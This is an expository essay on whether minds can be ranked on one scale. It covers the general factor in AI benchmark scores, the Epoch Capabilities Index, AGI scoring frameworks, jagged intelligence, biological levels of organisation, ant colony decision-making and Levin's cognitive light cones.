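AI models are easier to compare with one another than ravens are with chimpanzees, because they can all attempt the same benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks. Developers publish scores whenever they release a model, so researchers can repeat Spearman's analysis with models in place of schoolchildren and benchmarks in place of school subjects.

### One factor behind many benchmarks

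Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024) studied 591 language models on 12 benchmarks and found a general factor that accounted for about 66 per cent of the variance. Those models are now obsolete, but newer ones show the same pattern. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on 10 popular benchmarks and found a single factor that accounted for 75 per cent of the variance, well above the 40 to 60 per cent usually found in people.

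Epoch AI, a research group that collects benchmark results, measured how similarly pairs of benchmarks rank models. The median rank correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same type, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different types. If scores follow a bell curve, two benchmarks rank about one in five pairs of models in opposite orders at a correlation of 0.79, and about one in four at 0.68. How models rank on a coding test therefore predicts their order on a maths test nearly as well as it predicts their order on another coding test.

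Ilić and Gignac were reluctant to call this factor intelligence. As Krakauer describes their view, the models have general "achievement", which resembles accumulated knowledge more than the ability to solve new problems. The label makes little difference to a ranking of models. It matters more whether the factor would still appear in a different sample of models and tests.

### What inflates the correlations

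Release dates account for part of the factor. A model from 2025 beats one from 2019 at nearly everything, so a sample that spans many years will produce high correlations even if models of the same age have unrelated strengths. Krakauer tried to remove this effect for 19 models with scores on five benchmarks. He fitted a trend line to each benchmark's scores over time, then analysed how far each model lay above or below the line. Release date alone explained between 47 and 72 per cent of the variance in scores on each benchmark. Removing the trend reduced the first component's share of the variance from 90 to 77 per cent, but all ten correlations remained positive, so models that scored above the trend on one benchmark still tended to do so on the others.

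Model size is harder to deal with, because larger models do better on most tasks. In his University of Oxford thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) argues that the dominant factor in benchmark scores is often a stand-in for model size. He proposes a statistical model in which size affects capabilities and capabilities affect scores. It fits the data better than the usual factor model, and the dominant factor disappears.

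This finding doesn't change the ranking, since a large model that beats a small one on every test is still ahead, whatever the reason, but it does change how we should interpret the general factor. A sample of children aged five to fifteen would also show a very strong general factor, because older children are better at reading, running and arithmetic. That wouldn't show that ten-year-olds differ from one another in a single ability.

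Most models also learn from overlapping text, and many are closely related, so 156 models provide less evidence than 156 unrelated people would. Developers also know which benchmarks their customers read about. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) describes two explanations that could account for the same scores. In the "deep" explanation, models have one underlying ability, and developers who raise it improve everything at once. In the "contingent" explanation, there are many separate abilities, and developers work on each of them because customers want them all. This resembles the dispute over what explains *g* in people.

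Tasks that nobody has worked on should improve along with the rest in the deep world but not in the contingent one. Epoch AI suggests looking for an unusual benchmark that models haven't trained for and checking whether it correlates with the others, though outsiders rarely know what was in the training data. In a test of this kind, Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models three tasks that neuropsychologists use on patients. The models' combined scores correlated at 0.86 with their average on 11 standard benchmarks, as the deep view would predict. But one part, a set of visual puzzles about completing a pattern of shapes, correlated with that average at only 0.09. Ten models are too few to settle the matter.

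### Signs of further dimensions

When Epoch AI applied principal component analysis to a more varied set of benchmarks, the first component captured only about half the variance. The second component was barely distinguishable from chance. It gave positive weights to benchmarks of computer use and office work, and negative weights to vision and very hard maths. The five models highest on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Anthropic had concentrated on software agents, and its models were not exceptional at advanced maths. This is weak evidence for the contingent world.

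Krakauer argues that the general factor has been getting weaker. He analysed models from four periods separately, using four benchmarks covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition maths and coding. The first component explained 79 per cent of the variance up to February 2023, 92 per cent over the following year, 80 per cent in the middle of 2024 and 64 per cent from September 2024. He attributes the fall to specialisation, as some developers began training models to reason at length before answering.

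The last figure is weak evidence because it comes from only four models. For the previous period, which had seven models, Krakauer shuffled the scores at random to remove any real relation between benchmarks. One shuffle in twenty still produced a first component of at least 64 per cent, and such a result would be even more common with four models.

His comparison of the two middle periods is better, because each has seven models with scores on five benchmarks. Between those periods, the first component's share of the variance fell from 92 to 77 per cent. Specialisation may have caused the fall, but noise could have too. As models approach full marks on a benchmark, the remaining differences between them are mostly noise, which lowers correlations. Correlations would also fall if the models sampled were closer together in ability.

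Krakauer also removed the first component and looked at the correlations that remained among the five benchmarks. The ten correlations averaged −0.24, and seven were negative. He concludes that models give up skill in one area to gain it in another, but the method guarantees an average close to −0.24. The component weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so each model's five remaining scores must add up to about zero. Five equally variable scores that always add up to zero have an average correlation of exactly −1/4. The correlations that remained positive are more informative. Competition maths correlated with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic correlated with coding.

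*From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks, including long-document comprehension, social and ethical judgement, and graduate-level reasoning. Two models with almost the same overall rating from users, 1322 and 1316, had quite different profiles across the eight. The apparent conflict with the finding of a single factor is mostly due to method. Maimon and colleagues assumed that their factors were uncorrelated, which rules out a general factor above them. They also relied partly on a rule for counting factors that Krakauer criticises, in an appendix, for finding too many. Psychologists usually accept both a general factor and several narrower ones in people, and the evidence about models is compatible with the same arrangement.

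### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the most explicit attempt to put AI models on one scale. A plain average wouldn't work, because models from different years rarely take the same benchmarks. Developers stop reporting a benchmark once every new model gets nearly full marks. Epoch AI instead estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the capability of each model together, using the formula

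score = σ(α(C − D)).

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The logistic function σ, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. If the slope is 0.1, a model 10 points above the difficulty should score 73 per cent and one 20 points above it 88 per cent. If the slope is 0.2, a model 10 points above the difficulty should score 88 per cent.

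A computer finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the scores at once. This method can compare two models that have no benchmark in common if other models link them by sharing benchmarks with each. The scale has no maximum, and its zero and unit size are arbitrary. Epoch AI chose them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150.

All the slopes in the formula are positive, so a model with a higher C has a higher expected score on every benchmark. The formula therefore assumes that the more capable of any two models dominates the other, and it treats every exception as noise. A model that leads at coding and trails at maths still gets a single number, somewhere between what its coding and maths scores would separately suggest. Epoch AI partly makes up for this by publishing separate indices for maths, software engineering and cybersecurity. For instance, a model with a general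 index of 155 can do as well on maths benchmarks as expected of a model at 160. A highly specialised model may get a low general index despite being excellent in its field.

### Order without distances

Epoch AI describes the index as linear, meaning that a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) accepts that benchmarks can roughly order models but argues that no current index can measure the distances between them. If that is right, a graph of the scores can't show whether progress is speeding up.

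The distances in the index come largely from the logistic curve, on which moving from 80 to 90 per cent takes twice the gain in capability that moving from 50 to 60 per cent does. On a straight line, the two steps are equal. A straight line that stops at 0 and 100 per cent fits the benchmark data almost exactly as well, so the data give little reason to prefer one set of distances to the other. According to the essay, though, swapping one sensible curve for another would leave the overall picture much the same. Its stronger objection is that Epoch AI uses the same shape of curve for every benchmark, only shifted and stretched. If each benchmark could have its own rising curve, the data would determine only the order of the models.

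Changes in the benchmarks may also distort the trend. The index appears to show faster progress from 2024, when developers introduced models that reason at length. In the same period, researchers released many new benchmarks for maths, coding and reasoning, which separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones. Some of the apparent acceleration could therefore come from switching to tests that suit the new models. The essay calls this evidence "far from conclusive", because the data would also fit a real acceleration.

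The choice of scale can greatly change the relative sizes of the gaps between models. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5 come in that order on both this scale and Epoch AI's index. But the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 on an early version of the index, and about 30 times as large on METR's scale.

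Treating time horizons as amounts of capability also has odd consequences. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719 minutes. The gain of 426 minutes is larger than Opus 4.5's entire horizon, so a minor upgrade would count as a greater advance than all previous AI research. Counting doublings gives a more plausible result, since Opus 4.6 is 1.3 doublings above Opus 4.5, which is 8.2 doublings above a model with a horizon of one minute. The essay favours something like this second scale, because the time people need for a task seems to grow exponentially with its difficulty. But the only support for this choice is that it seems plausible, and others may find different results plausible.

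Even if an index measured distances perfectly, they would be distances in benchmark success, which is only a guide to what people want to know. The essay makes a comparison with footballers' running speed. We can measure speed on a ratio scale, and faster players are better, other things being equal, but nobody thinks that a player who runs twice as fast is twice as good.

Some comparisons of distance still hold despite these objections. On any scale that keeps the models in order, the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-5 must be larger than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5, because the first gap contains the second. People can also sometimes rank gaps when neither contains the other. The essay's example is that the United States is much further from North Korea than from Iceland in how democratic it is. Bostrom's claim about the village idiot and Einstein could be true in this rough sense, but it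 would need support from a judgement of this kind, because no benchmark index can provide it.

The order of the models can also depend on which benchmarks are included. If Epoch AI added many difficult coding benchmarks, a model that was unusually good at coding would rise and might overtake a close rival. Large leads would survive such a change, but the order of the two or three best models in a given month may not.

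### Putting people on the scale

The same essay suggests that a single index works for models, and a general factor for people, because the members of each group are built alike. On this view, each group has its own common axis, and the two axes are only loosely related. If this is right, one index should fail when applied to both groups.

An extension of the ECI from September 2026 supports this. It added nine tiers of people as test-takers, from the average person up to committees of domain experts. A version with one axis worked only after its builders removed eight benchmarks that people find easy. Most people get nearly full marks on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI, which involve working out a rule from a few coloured grids, but do little better than guessing on GPQA, a graduate-level science test. Many models show the opposite pattern. A single number for each test-taker cannot account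 for both patterns, so the builders switched to four axes. The four-axis version predicted held-out scores far better than the one-axis version.

In the four-axis version, each test-taker has four abilities, and each benchmark has four weights that determine how much each ability counts. The formula adds up the weighted abilities, so a strong ability can make up for a weak one. It then subtracts the benchmark's difficulty and applies a logistic curve that starts at the score expected from guessing. The builders also tried a formula in which a benchmark requires all its abilities at once, but they couldn't get a stable solution for it.

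Each axis takes its name from the benchmarks that depend most purely on it. The table shows where the best models stood at the end of August 2026.

| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Best models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 | Probably above the average person, below domain experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath | Above every tier, including committees of experts |
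| Agentic capabilities | Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro | About level with skilled generalists |
| Older question answering | BoolQ, OpenBookQA | Unknown |

The last row is unknown because nobody had run those old tests on the newest models. People still lead on that axis in the available scores, but those scores cover only models from mid-2024 or earlier.

The best models lead human experts by a wide margin on individual science tests. On GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, the best model scored 94.6 per cent and domain experts 81.2 per cent. On a chemistry test the figures were 80.9 and 43.3 per cent. But every model since 2023 ranks above all the human tiers on the science axis, which is hard to believe if the axis measures the ability to do science. It seems to reward remembering facts from many fields, which a chemist who knows her own field thoroughly has no reason to do.

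The index places people using little data and several assumptions. Only 6 per cent of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and the average test-taker has about six scores. With so few, several different solutions fitted equally well, so the builders added two assumptions to settle on one set of axes. One is that each new release in a family of models probably improves on the last, unless the scores show otherwise. The other is a fixed rule that domain experts are at least as good as skilled generalists on every axis, and committees at least as good as their members. The order of most human tiers is therefore an input to the index, and no data could have overturned it.

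Even then, ten computer runs gave two different answers about people. Six runs put the best models above the average person in fluid intelligence. The other four put them below, but close to overtaking every human tier in agentic work. Both answers fit the scores equally well, so the index doesn't show whether the best models of August 2026 were better or worse than an average person at abstract puzzles. Based on the six runs, models would match domain experts in fluid intelligence in spring 2027 if recent trends continued. That forecast may already be too slow, because a month later GPT-6 Astra suddenly improved on the newer ARC-AGI-3 games.

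Haznitrama and colleagues found that people and most models had difficulty with different versions of the same tasks, which makes them hard to rank on one scale. In one task, a player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and has to avoid boxes that can't contain one. Eleven people did almost perfectly when they could see a record of their earlier moves, and slightly worse when they had to remember them. The models always had the record but had trouble using it, and several scored close to zero on the harder version with images. When the researchers added a description in words, which contained no new information, GPT-5's score rose from 0.631 to 0.989. Pattern puzzles were easier for people as pictures and easier for models as text. Across all the conditions, only two of the ten models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had difficulty with roughly the same ones as people. Those two were among the strongest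 models tested, so the mismatch may shrink as models improve, but with so few people in the sample this is only suggestive.

### Scales based on the world's population

*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* uses 18 separate scales for abilities such as reasoning, attention and knowledge, and defines each level by how many people in the world could succeed at it. Each step up a scale was originally meant to make success ten times rarer, so if 10 per cent of people could succeed at one level, 1 per cent could succeed at the next.

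Nobody has tested a representative sample of humanity, so the researchers asked language models to estimate how the whole world would do from the results of a group that had been tested. They checked this method by having the models predict a full sample's results from those of a subgroup, such as women or younger people. On one set of reasoning tests, the predictions were off by 3 to 4 percentage points. On an international school test of maths and science, they were off by 12 to 16 points, and their correlation with the true results was between 0.5 and 0.7. The models' adjustments made the estimates for the school test worse, since assuming that the full sample would do as well as the subgroup gave a correlation of about 0.83.

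The steps differed greatly in size. On the scale for volume, which concerns how much material a task involves, one step made success about 32 times rarer. A step made success about 17 times rarer for attention and about 5 times rarer for knowledge, but made almost no difference for comprehension. Two steps therefore made success about a thousand times rarer for volume but only about 26 times rarer for knowledge, so a model at level 4 on both scales would not be equally exceptional on both. The new figures are meant to correct for this, and they place current AI's knowledge further above the human range than its other abilities.

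Such a scale has meaningful units as long as some people succeed. If each step makes success ten times rarer, success by only one of the world's eight billion people corresponds to about level 10. Above that, where superintelligence begins, no human results exist to fix the size of a step, and distinguishing between two machines that both beat everyone alive would require a different scale.

### Jagged profiles

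Researchers call an AI system "jagged" when some of its abilities are far above the human level and others are far below it. The word comes from a 2023 experiment with management consultants by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who described a "jagged technological frontier". According to *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), AI greatly improved the consultants' work on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that looked similar. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy later used the term "jagged intelligence".

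Gans explains mathematically why this unevenness might last. He imagines tasks arranged along a line, with randomly scattered points where the model has the correct answer. Between two points, the model estimates the answer from the nearest ones, and its errors grow with the length of the gap. He compares the gaps to the spans of a bridge. If half the spans are 2 metres long and half are 8, the average span is 5 metres. But someone crossing the bridge walks 80 per cent of the distance on the long spans, so the average weighted by distance is 6.8 metres. Benchmark averages can similarly underestimate how often users meet a model's weaknesses, because a task is more likely to fall in a long gap than a short one.

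In this picture, more training adds points. Doubling the number of points shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but the longer spans still make up 80 per cent of the distance the user travels. The model becomes more reliable everywhere but stays just as uneven in proportion.

Even so, the model may eventually be worse than people at only a few tasks. Suppose that a person does better than the model only where a gap is more than twice the current average length. In Gans's random model, about 41 per cent of tasks fall in such gaps. If the number of points doubles and the person's ability stays the same, the share drops to 9 per cent. After another doubling it is 0.3 per cent, though it never reaches zero. A machine like this would eventually be superintelligent by Bostrom's definition but never quite by I. J. Good's. The calculation assumes that training adds knowledge evenly. If developers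 neglected some kinds of task, the long gaps there would remain.

### Scores and levels for general intelligence

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, combine an AI system's uneven abilities into a single percentage. They count a system as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. They score systems out of 10 on each of ten broad abilities from the leading hierarchical theory of human intelligence, and a system needs all 100 points to count as AGI. The table shows their results for GPT-4, released in 2023, and GPT-5, released in 2025.

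| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning on new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 does at least as well as GPT-4 in every row, so it ranks above GPT-4 under any set of positive weights. The totals also suggest that GPT-5 is about twice as close to human level, but that depends on the weights. Without the first three rows, for example, GPT-4 would have 13 per cent of the available points and GPT-5 40 per cent, about three times as many.

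Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable and that the total may mislead. For example, a system with 90 points in total but none for storing memories would have a kind of amnesia and forget by the next day what its user taught it. They compare a mind to an engine, whose power is limited by its weakest part, and recommend publishing the whole profile of scores. The engine comparison fits poorly with adding up the points, because a strong part can make up for a weak one in a sum.

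The score also can't rank anything above a well-educated adult. A system that gets 10 points for mathematics gets no more for proving theorems that no mathematician could prove. It can therefore fall short of AGI while far exceeding people in several areas. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that AI systems are "far smarter on some specific tasks". Their scale measures how much of the ordinary human range a system covers, so a system with 57 points isn't simply 43 points less intelligent than a person.

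The Levels of AGI framework, which Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2023, grades AI performance by comparison with people and extends above the human range. An "emerging" system does about as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better. "Competent", "expert" and "virtuoso" systems reach at least the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and a "superhuman" system outperforms everybody. Percentiles give only a rank order, so the steps between levels are not necessarily equal. To reach a level of general intelligence, a system has to perform at that level on most cognitive tasks, though it may be much better at some.

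Morris and colleagues grade generality separately from performance, as either narrow or general. They classed the chess program Stockfish as superhuman but narrow, and the chatbots of 2023 as emerging but general. On the resulting grid, a general system at expert level ranks above both a general system at competent level and a narrow system at expert level. Stockfish and a 2023 chatbot can't be ranked against each other on the grid, because Stockfish performs at a higher level but the chatbot is more general. The linear model of intelligence would have ranked the chatbot higher.

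## Level of organisation and capability compared

The Levels of AGI framework defines levels by performance, so a system at a higher level performs better by definition. In biology, a level is usually a position in a hierarchy of parts and wholes, so a colony is at a higher level than its ants. That position would imply that the colony is better at solving problems only if wholes always outperformed their parts.

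### Parts, wholes and watches

The best-known list of levels comes from a 1958 paper by the philosophers Paul Oppenheim and Hilary Putnam. Their six levels, from lowest to highest, are elementary particles, atoms, molecules, cells, multicellular living things and social groups. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Levels of Organization in Biology* (2018), they hoped that scientists would eventually explain each level in terms of the one below it. The levels are ordered by what things are made of, not by what they can do, so a social group ranks above any individual person, even one who is more capable than the group.

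In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon asked why nested structures are so common. He used "hierarchy" for any system whose subsystems have their own subsystems, whether or not anyone is in charge. An army is a hierarchy in this sense, and so are a book, with its chapters and paragraphs, and a diamond, whose carbon atoms contain smaller particles.

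Simon explained the advantage of nesting with a parable about two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Whenever the telephone rings, Tempus has to put down his unfinished watch, and it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and then joins ten larger units into a watch. When he is interrupted, he loses only his work on the unit he is assembling.

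Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of an interruption each time either man adds a part. Tempus gets through 1,000 parts without one only about once in 23,000 attempts, while Hora completes a unit nine times in ten. On average, Tempus has to add some 2.3 million parts to finish a watch. Hora needs 111 units for his, which takes about 1,170 additions, so he is roughly 2,000 times as fast. (Simon's own estimate was 4,000, but he counted only five parts for each of Hora's attempts, although most of them succeed and use all ten.)

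Simon concluded that complex systems evolve much faster if there are stable intermediate forms, and that this is why so many of them are hierarchies. He didn't take the number from his watchmaker example seriously as an estimate for evolution. Nesting affects which designs get finished rather than how well they work, so his argument doesn't imply that Hora's watches keep better time.

Simon also explained why scientists can often treat a subsystem as a single unit. He imagined a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, well-insulated rooms, and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those within each room reach the same temperature in a few hours, but the rooms take days to do so. After the first few hours, one thermometer per room is enough. Simon called such systems nearly decomposable, because interactions within each subsystem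 are much stronger than interactions between subsystems. In the short run, each subsystem behaves almost independently, and in the long run, only the overall state of the others affects it. Levels can therefore be based on measurements of how strongly things interact, so a room is one level above its cubicles whatever it is used for.

New levels have arisen several times in the history of life. In *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry described eight major changes. In many of them, things that had reproduced independently came to reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. Genes joined into chromosomes, simple cells combined into the complex cells of animals and plants, single cells formed bodies, and some solitary insects formed colonies. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry denied that evolution must lead to greater complexity. Bacteria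 have stayed single-celled for billions of years and still flourish.

Ranking living things by how many of these joining events occurred in their ancestry would produce a single order with many ties, but that order would be a poor guide to intelligence. A termite colony would rank above an octopus, which lives alone, and the octopus would tie with a solitary beetle.

### Whether levels run through all of nature

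Ranking by number of levels assumes that levels in different organisms correspond. The philosopher Angela Potochnik and the ecologist Brian McGill denied this in 2012. They argued that nature would have layers only if things at each level always combined into things at the next, and they don't. A blue whale and a yeast cell are both organisms, but the whale's parts include organs and tissues, while the yeast's include a nucleus and a membrane. Bacteria in the whale's gut are both organisms and parts of an organism.

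The philosopher Markus Eronen proposed replacing levels with better-defined notions, such as scales of size. Size puts everything in one order, including pairs such as an oak and an ant colony, which nesting leaves unranked. But size can't fully replace levels. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, cells vary so much in size that no range of sizes matches what biologists mean by the cellular level.

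The philosophers Carl Craver and William Bechtel keep the idea of levels but apply it only within a single mechanism. Their standard example is an animal finding its way through a maze. This depends on a map formed in the hippocampus, a part of the brain. The map depends on changes in the connections between neurons, which depend on receptor molecules. Each item is a working part of the one before, so the order is clear. But this order doesn't extend to other mechanisms, and even within this one it leaves many pairs unranked. For instance, a binding site on a receptor and a protein in a neighbouring structure are neither on the same level nor on different ones. Craver accepts this and suggests that being "at the same level" may not mean anything.

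Daniel Brooks and Eronen himself defended talk of levels in 2018 as a practical aid that helps scientists decide which details of a system to study. The philosopher William Wimsatt thinks that levels are real and occur at scales where nature is especially regular and predictable. But he describes the psychological and social realms, where minds and societies would have to be ranked, as mostly "thickets" of causes too tangled to sort into levels.

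Levels within a mechanism seem to meet the critics' objections best, but they are the least useful for building a single scale. A neuron is at a lower level than the brain it works in, but levels of this kind provide no way to rank a person against an ant colony.

### Colonies against single ants

Where one thing does contain another, there is a tempting argument that the whole must be at least as capable:

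1. A whole contains its parts and can use them.
2. So it can leave each task to whichever part does it best.
3. So it does at least as well as any of its parts on every task.

If a whole could always do whatever its best part can do, every ant colony would be at least as capable as any of its ants at every task. That assumption is doubtful, because a whole may have no way to find its best part or to let that part decide.

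Sasaki, Granovskiy, Mann and colleagues (2013) compared ant colonies with isolated workers in *Ant colonies outperform individuals when a sensory discrimination task is difficult*. The ants, of the genus *Temnothorax*, prefer dark nests and had to choose between two sites. One was always dark, and the researchers varied the brightness of the other to make the choice easier or harder.

When the sites were almost equally dark, colonies were more likely than single ants to choose the darker one, but single ants did better when the difference was large. In the easiest choices, single ants picked the darker nest about 90 per cent of the time, whereas colonies never did better than about 80 per cent, according to *Madness of Crowds* (Yong, 2013), a report on the experiment for *National Geographic*.

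When an ant colony chooses between two sites, a worker that likes one leads a nestmate to it, and if the second ant likes it too, she fetches another. Better sites gain support faster. Once enough ants favour a site, the workers stop leading nestmates there and start carrying them. This positive feedback can turn a slight difference between the sites into a clear majority for the better one, even though many ants have seen only one of them. But if many ants happen to find the worse site early, they can commit the colony to it before the better one has built up support. A lone ant usually visits both sites and compares them, and can make an easy choice correctly nine times in ten, but the colony has no way of leaving the decision to one ant.

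Neither the colony nor the single ant is better at every choice, so which ranks higher overall depends on how the choices are weighted. If close choices are much more common than easy ones, the colony makes fewer mistakes overall. Weighting mistakes by how serious they are would help the single ant, because moving into the slightly brighter of two dark nests presumably does little harm.

Colonies have other advantages over single ants. Sasaki and Pratt (2012), in *Groups have a larger cognitive capacity than individuals*, studied choice overload, in which more options lead to worse decisions. According to *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants* (2026), single ants suffer from it and colonies don't. Single ants can also be swayed by decoys, inferior options whose presence changes the choice between two better ones. When two nests are more alike,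 single ants take longer to move, while colonies move sooner.

These comparisons may be unfair to the single ants. *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals* notes that workers rarely make such decisions alone and did not evolve to live alone. Their success at the easy choices is therefore more impressive, but some of their failures could result from isolation.

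Life in a colony may also make its members simpler. In *Individual versus social complexity, with particular reference to ant colonies*, Anderson and McShea (2001) argue that individual ants tend to be less complex in species whose colonies are more complex. A worker that does only part of a job needs fewer abilities than an insect that has to do everything for itself. McShea later reported a similar pattern in cells, with fewer kinds of internal parts in the cells of animals and plants than in free-living single-celled species.

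If Anderson and McShea are right, the gap between a complex colony and its workers is partly due to the workers having lost abilities. Comparing a colony with a solitary wasp would better show what living together adds. Their claim also counts against any ranking in which everything improves from one level to the next, since the workers become simpler as the colony becomes more complex.

### When a group is an agent

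A colony can be ranked against an ant as a mind only if the colony itself pursues goals. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit say that an agent needs states that represent how the world is, states that specify how it should be, and the capacity to change the world to match. A group is an agent if its organisation gives the group as a whole these features. Each person in a bus queue wants to board, but the queue has no goal of its own, so it is not an agent.

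Having members who are agents isn't enough, because their views may not combine into a coherent one. Suppose a committee of three will fund a project only if it is both safe and affordable.

| | Safe? | Affordable? | Fund it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second member | Yes | No | No |
| Third member | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every member of a committee can be consistent while the majority holds that a project meets both conditions for funding and shouldn't get the money. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting rule can accept every combination of consistent opinions, treat all members and all questions alike, and always give a complete and consistent set of answers.

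The committee can avoid the contradiction by voting only on safety and cost and deriving its decision from those two votes. It would then fund a project that two of its three members oppose. List and Pettit see this as a reason to treat a well-organised group as an agent in its own right, since it can hold a view that most of its members reject.

An ant colony choosing a nest seems to qualify, because it gathers information about sites, favours dark ones and moves to the site it chooses. Humanity as a whole is a more doubtful case, because it has no procedure for settling what it believes or wants. The "combined intellect of humanity" on Bostrom's axis may therefore describe a collection of minds, not one mind that can rank above or below a machine. We could still ask what all those people would achieve if they cooperated, but the answer would depend on how they were organised.

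Biologists use a different test for whether something can have goals. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, ask what would happen if we moved it elsewhere within its normal surroundings. If it could maintain itself and reproduce without being fitted into a particular position, it is a candidate for having goals. If it survives only as a correctly connected part, any goal belongs to the larger whole.

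Something at a higher level of organisation isn't always a better candidate. A human gene fails the test because a cell can copy it only as part of a longer stretch of DNA. Many cells pass, but most tissues and organs fail because they die unless a surgeon reconnects their blood supply. Most whole organisms pass, and so do many insect colonies. Beekeepers routinely move entire hives.

Bourrat and Barron admit that the result of their test depends on which surroundings count as normal. They also restrict the test to living things and to the goals of survival and reproduction. A chess program would fail it despite playing to win, so the test is less useful than List and Pettit's for comparing organisms with machines.

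### Comparing minds by the size of their goals

In *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"*, the biologist Michael Levin (2019) proposes comparing agents of any composition, including cells, animals, swarms and machines, by the size of the goals that each can pursue. He draws a boundary around the most distant events, in space and time, that a system can measure and try to influence. He calls the region inside it the system's cognitive light cone, after the diagrams physicists use to show which events can affect one another.

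A tick has a tiny cone because it responds to its immediate surroundings and has little memory. A dog remembers a good deal, but Levin says nobody can make it care about events two weeks ahead or several miles away. People can remember events from most of a century, plan decades ahead and worry about the death of the sun. One body contains many overlapping cones because its cells and organs also pursue their own goals.

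Levin uses cancer to show how a cone can shrink. Healthy cells exchange electrical signals and work together to maintain a body for up to a century. A cancer cell that loses contact with its neighbours treats the rest of the body as its environment, and its growth may kill both the body and itself within a year. In one experiment he cites, researchers made normal pigment cells in tadpoles spread like a cancer by changing the voltage across the membranes of certain other cells, without altering any genes. This is good evidence that electrical signals help hold a body together, but it doesn't show that the size of a goal measures intelligence.

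Light cones can be ranked when one lies entirely inside another. The system with the larger cone has the greater reach, as people do compared with ticks. This is a form of dominance, so it doesn't rank pairs in which one system reaches further in space and the other further in time. Suppose system P pursues goals up to 10 kilometres away and 100 days ahead, and system Q pursues goals up to 100 kilometres away and 5 days ahead. Multiplying distance by time gives P 1,000 and Q 500, so P ranks first. If we cube the distance, because space has three dimensions, P gets 100,000 and Q gets 5 million, so Q ranks first. Levin's diagrams show all three dimensions of space on one axis and don't specify which calculation to use. He calls his measure "semi-quantitative" and says that the spectrum of selves is not a simple linear one.

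The cone also leaves out what a system can detect within its reach. A dog in a park can follow a scent that its owner can't smell, although the owner has the larger cone.

The size of an agent's goals is useful for comparing minds, but it also leaves out whether the agent succeeds. Levin and Resnik (2026), in *Mind Everywhere*, say that an agent can pursue a goal it never reaches and perhaps never could. They therefore treat goal size separately from the kind of problem the agent faces and how competently the agent solves it. An ant colony looking for a nest tries to house all its members, so its goal is larger than a single worker's, but a lone worker chooses better than the colony when one nest is obviously darker.

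Levin and Resnik also list 26 features they associate with intelligence, from persistence and learning to language and morality. Roughly, the more of these an agent has, the more intelligent they consider it. A thermostat has the first two, persistence and plasticity, so they count it as slightly intelligent. But ranking agents this way would again require weighting the features, for example by deciding whether language counts for more than planning. *Cognition all the way down 2.0* (Chis-Ciure and Levin, 2025) proposes another measure, based on how efficiently a system searches for solutions. The paper applies it to one kind of problem at a time, which gives many scales instead of one.

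Bourrat and Barron object that Levin is too generous in attributing goals to tissues, and they warn against crediting a part with a purpose that belongs to the whole. Such mistakes can mislead research. Biologists once thought that worker bees existed to serve their queen, so they overlooked that the workers collectively control her. If tissues have no goals of their own, they have no light cones to measure and no place in the comparison.

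Another objection is to the words Levin applies to every kind of system. *On the prospects of basal cognition research becoming fully evolutionary* (2025) describes sceptics who doubt that "learning" or "memory" in organisms without neurons is anything like what psychologists study in animals. If they are right, a bacterium and a dog may appear on the same axis only because scientists use one word for two different processes.

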